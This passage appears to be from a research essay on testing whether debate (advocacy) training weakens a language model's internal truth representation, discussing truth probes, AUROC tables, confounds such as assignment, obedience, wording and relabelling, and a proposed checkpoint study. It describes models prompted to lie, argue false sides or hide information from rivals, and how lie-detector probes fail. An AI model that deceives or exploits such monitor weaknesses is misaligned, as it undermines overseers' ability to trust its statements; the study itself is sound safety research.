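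Data covering only three of the four cases aren't enough either. If the data lack attacked falsehoods, a probe could take a signal for "the debater is on the right side" and subtract a signal for "this is the assigned answer". Defended and attacked truths would both score 0 and defended falsehoods would score −1, so the probe would separate truths from falsehoods perfectly on these data. But an attacked falsehood would score 1, higher than any truth.

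With all four cases in equal numbers, no weighted sum of these two signals can separate true from false. A probe that succeeds has to use something else that goes with truth. The researcher can then check it on each pair of cases. Ideal probes for the three properties would have these AUROCs for truth:

| What the probe detects | Debater on the right side | Debater on the wrong side | Defended answers only | Attacked answers only |
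| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assignment | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Being on the right side | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A real probe may combine these signals, and training can change their relative strength. Imagine a frozen probe whose score is 1 for a true answer plus k for an assigned one. Before training, k is 0.5, and the model represents the assignment weakly. After training, k is 2:

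| | Defended truth | Attacked truth | Defended falsehood | Attacked falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before (k = 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After (k = 2) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When the debater is assigned the wrong side, it attacks the true answer and defends a false one. Before training, the probe gives the true answer a score of 1 and the false answer 0.5. After training, the true answer still scores 1 but the false answer scores 2, so the probe's AUROC on these pairs falls from 1 to 0. Yet a true answer still scores 1 point more than a false one with the same assignment. The AUROC for defended answers alone therefore stays at 1, which shows that the truth signal is intact. A researcher should expect this pattern if advocacy training mainly strengthens the components that carry the assigned answer.

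### Obedience and likelihood as false leads

A probe fitted on plain facts has no assignments in its training data, but what it detects is still ambiguous. In ordinary conversation, a true answer is usually also the more likely one and the one that best follows instructions. These properties separate when a model is assigned a false answer, because it follows instructions by defending that answer.

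The best test of this problem comes from role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered a question truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a Party member from *1984*. A probe could separate these answers just by detecting the character prompt, so the researchers also placed both answers after the same character prompt, where the truthful answer is out of character.

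They built a separate test for obedience. The model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. The results for some of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Data used to fit the probe | AUROC, different prompts | AUROC, same character prompt | AUROC, obedience test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
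| Plain facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts in chat format plus forced-opposite answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The forced-opposite examples in the last row are like assigning a debater the wrong side. For example, the prompt might tell the model always to answer "No" and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supply both "Yes" and "No" as replies and label them by the facts, so the true reply is the one that disobeys the prompt. Without these examples, the same kind of probe almost always ranked false replies above true ones on the obedience test.

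The perfect score on the obedience test isn't surprising, because the researchers designed the training data to produce it. The result for character prompts is better evidence, since the probe's training data included no flat-earthers. But the truthful answers there were written in an assistant's measured tone and the false ones in a character's, so a probe could use tone to help tell them apart. The researchers also expect other confounds to remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on their tests for obedience, likelihood and a character's beliefs, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

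None of this involved changing the models' weights, so a probe trained on plain facts could fail on debate claims even before any advocacy training. Researchers have to measure its accuracy at that point. If training makes the model follow its assignment more closely, the probe could get worse on falsehoods the model defends even though the model's information about truth is unchanged.

### Changes of wording and changes of label

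Advocacy training also changes what the model writes. Arnesen and colleagues' debater quoted nearly twice as much after training, so a probe applied to each checkpoint's own speeches would score a different kind of text each time.

Wording matters even for probes refitted on the new text. In most tests of how brittle probes are, researchers fit on one kind of statement and test on another, and a failure may reflect only a poor probe. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, instead fitted and tested probes on the same altered statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged clauses to sound like Yoda, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They then compared AUROC with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model:

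perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

On simple statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. The same happened across four model families. The decline was just as steep on exam questions that the model answered correctly. By the earlier definitions, the representation weakened, and this happened without any training.

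The pattern has exceptions. Negation left the AUROC of a non-linear probe almost unchanged, whereas translation lowered it without raising perplexity much. Some of the drop in AUROC may also come from the text itself, because a typo in a city's name or a poor translation can remove the fact that makes a statement true. Either way, if the wording changes between checkpoints in a before-and-after study, a lower AUROC isn't evidence of damage from training, even when the probe has been refitted.

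Keeping the wording fixed helps but may not be enough, because a model trained on thousands of debate speeches may assign a lower probability to a bare sentence about Baghdad than it did before. Recording the perplexity of every test statement at every checkpoint would show whether perplexity rises, and whether it rises most for the statements the probe now gets wrong.

Changing which statements count as true can also shift a probe. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some used invented names, such as a city called Norminsk in the country of Jamoates. Others came from well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific Ocean. The researchers fitted a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then refitted it on the same activations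 with one of these groups labelled as true.

Relabelling the invented names flipped up to 40% of the probe's truth judgments, with the largest effect on word definitions, while relabelling the familiar fiction flipped at most 8.2%. True and false statements were well separated across sixteen models, so the instability came mainly from where the probe placed the unfamiliar cases.

Debates about short stories contain many such cases. A claim about why a fictional family is travelling may be true in the story, but the family doesn't exist. An obscure story is also less familiar than Bikini Bottom. Debaters also make claims that the story doesn't settle. If a researcher labels those claims as false at one checkpoint and leaves them out at the next, the truth direction could appear to rotate even though only the labels have changed.

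### Measuring the checkpoints of a debater

A study of advocacy training can control for these problems by preparing the test material before training starts. The material should include plain facts with no debate prompt, neutral sentences stating the answer to each debate question, and complete arguments for both answers. The original model or human writers can supply the arguments, which should be similar in length and amount of quotation. Every checkpoint then reads the same texts, which all end with the same kind of sentence so that the probe is applied at a comparable position. Scoring each checkpoint's own speeches is also useful because a monitor would have to read them, but those scores could change because the writing changed rather than the model's representation of truth.

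Each debate question should appear with both assignments and both answers, which gives four cases in equal numbers. A complete argument can appear once as the debater's own speech and once as the opponent's. With 500 questions, the neutral sentences alone give 2,000 examples. The researcher might reserve 150 questions, or 600 examples, for testing, and should keep all questions about the same story on the same side of the split, because a probe could otherwise memorise details of the story. The order of the two answers in the prompt should vary independently of which is true. Claims that the story leaves open need a separate label, assigned by the same rules throughout.

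The first checkpoint should be the original model, before it learns to imitate debate speeches. Later ones should come after the imitation stage and at several points during the rewarded stage. At the first checkpoint, the researcher fits one probe on plain facts and another on all four kinds of debate answer, then freezes both. At each later checkpoint, the researcher tests the frozen probes and also fits new ones with the same method, examples and regularisation strength. The AUROCs for each pair of cases matter more than a single average, because a stronger assignment signal can hide an intact truth signal. Reporting results for every layer would show whether a failure is confined to the last few, as in Jayabahu's game.

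The control directions described earlier need the same treatment. For debates, they should include one for whether the prompt lists a sentence's answer first. The direction for the assignment should be examined separately, because advocacy training could plausibly strengthen it.

Adding a truth direction to the activations isn't enough for the causal test, because it may only bias the model towards one answer. In a prompted Gemma model, Jayabahu varied the strength of the added direction and counted how often the model admitted to rivals that the digit was 1. This rate ranged from 37 to 52% with the mixed probe's direction, and from 16 to 93% with the ally-only direction, which was the worse truth detector. Deleting a direction can also mislead. When Jayabahu deleted the direction from a reward-trained Gemma model, the model's behaviour stayed the same, but a new probe could still read the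 digit perfectly, so the deletion hadn't removed the information it was meant to remove.

A better test uses pairs of prompts that are identical, including the assigned answer, except for one sentence in the story that changes which answer is correct. The researcher copies activations from one run into the other, starting at the changed sentence, then asks the model neutrally which answer the story supports. In a second version, the model writes its speech instead, and the researcher checks whether it chooses different evidence. If the copied activations change the neutral answer as often as they did before training but no longer affect the speech, the model has learned to ignore the truth when debating but still uses it elsewhere.

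Finally, the study needs a matched run without advocacy. A second copy of the model would train on the same stories, with the same number of updates and learning rate, but be rewarded for fairly explaining the story's evidence about each answer. A third copy would argue only for true answers, as suggested earlier. Each run needs several random seeds. In Jayabahu's game, three seeds of one small Qwen model, prompted to lie, gave ally-only AUROCs of 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531, so with only one seed, the conclusion could have depended on which was used.

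The clearest evidence that the model's representation of truth has weakened would be a refitted probe that does worse on the fixed text in all four comparisons and in every seed, by clearly more than in the matched run. A drop that also appears on plain facts extends beyond the debates. If the drop appears only when the debater is on the wrong side, the first possibility to check is that the probe has started to track the assigned answer instead of the truth.
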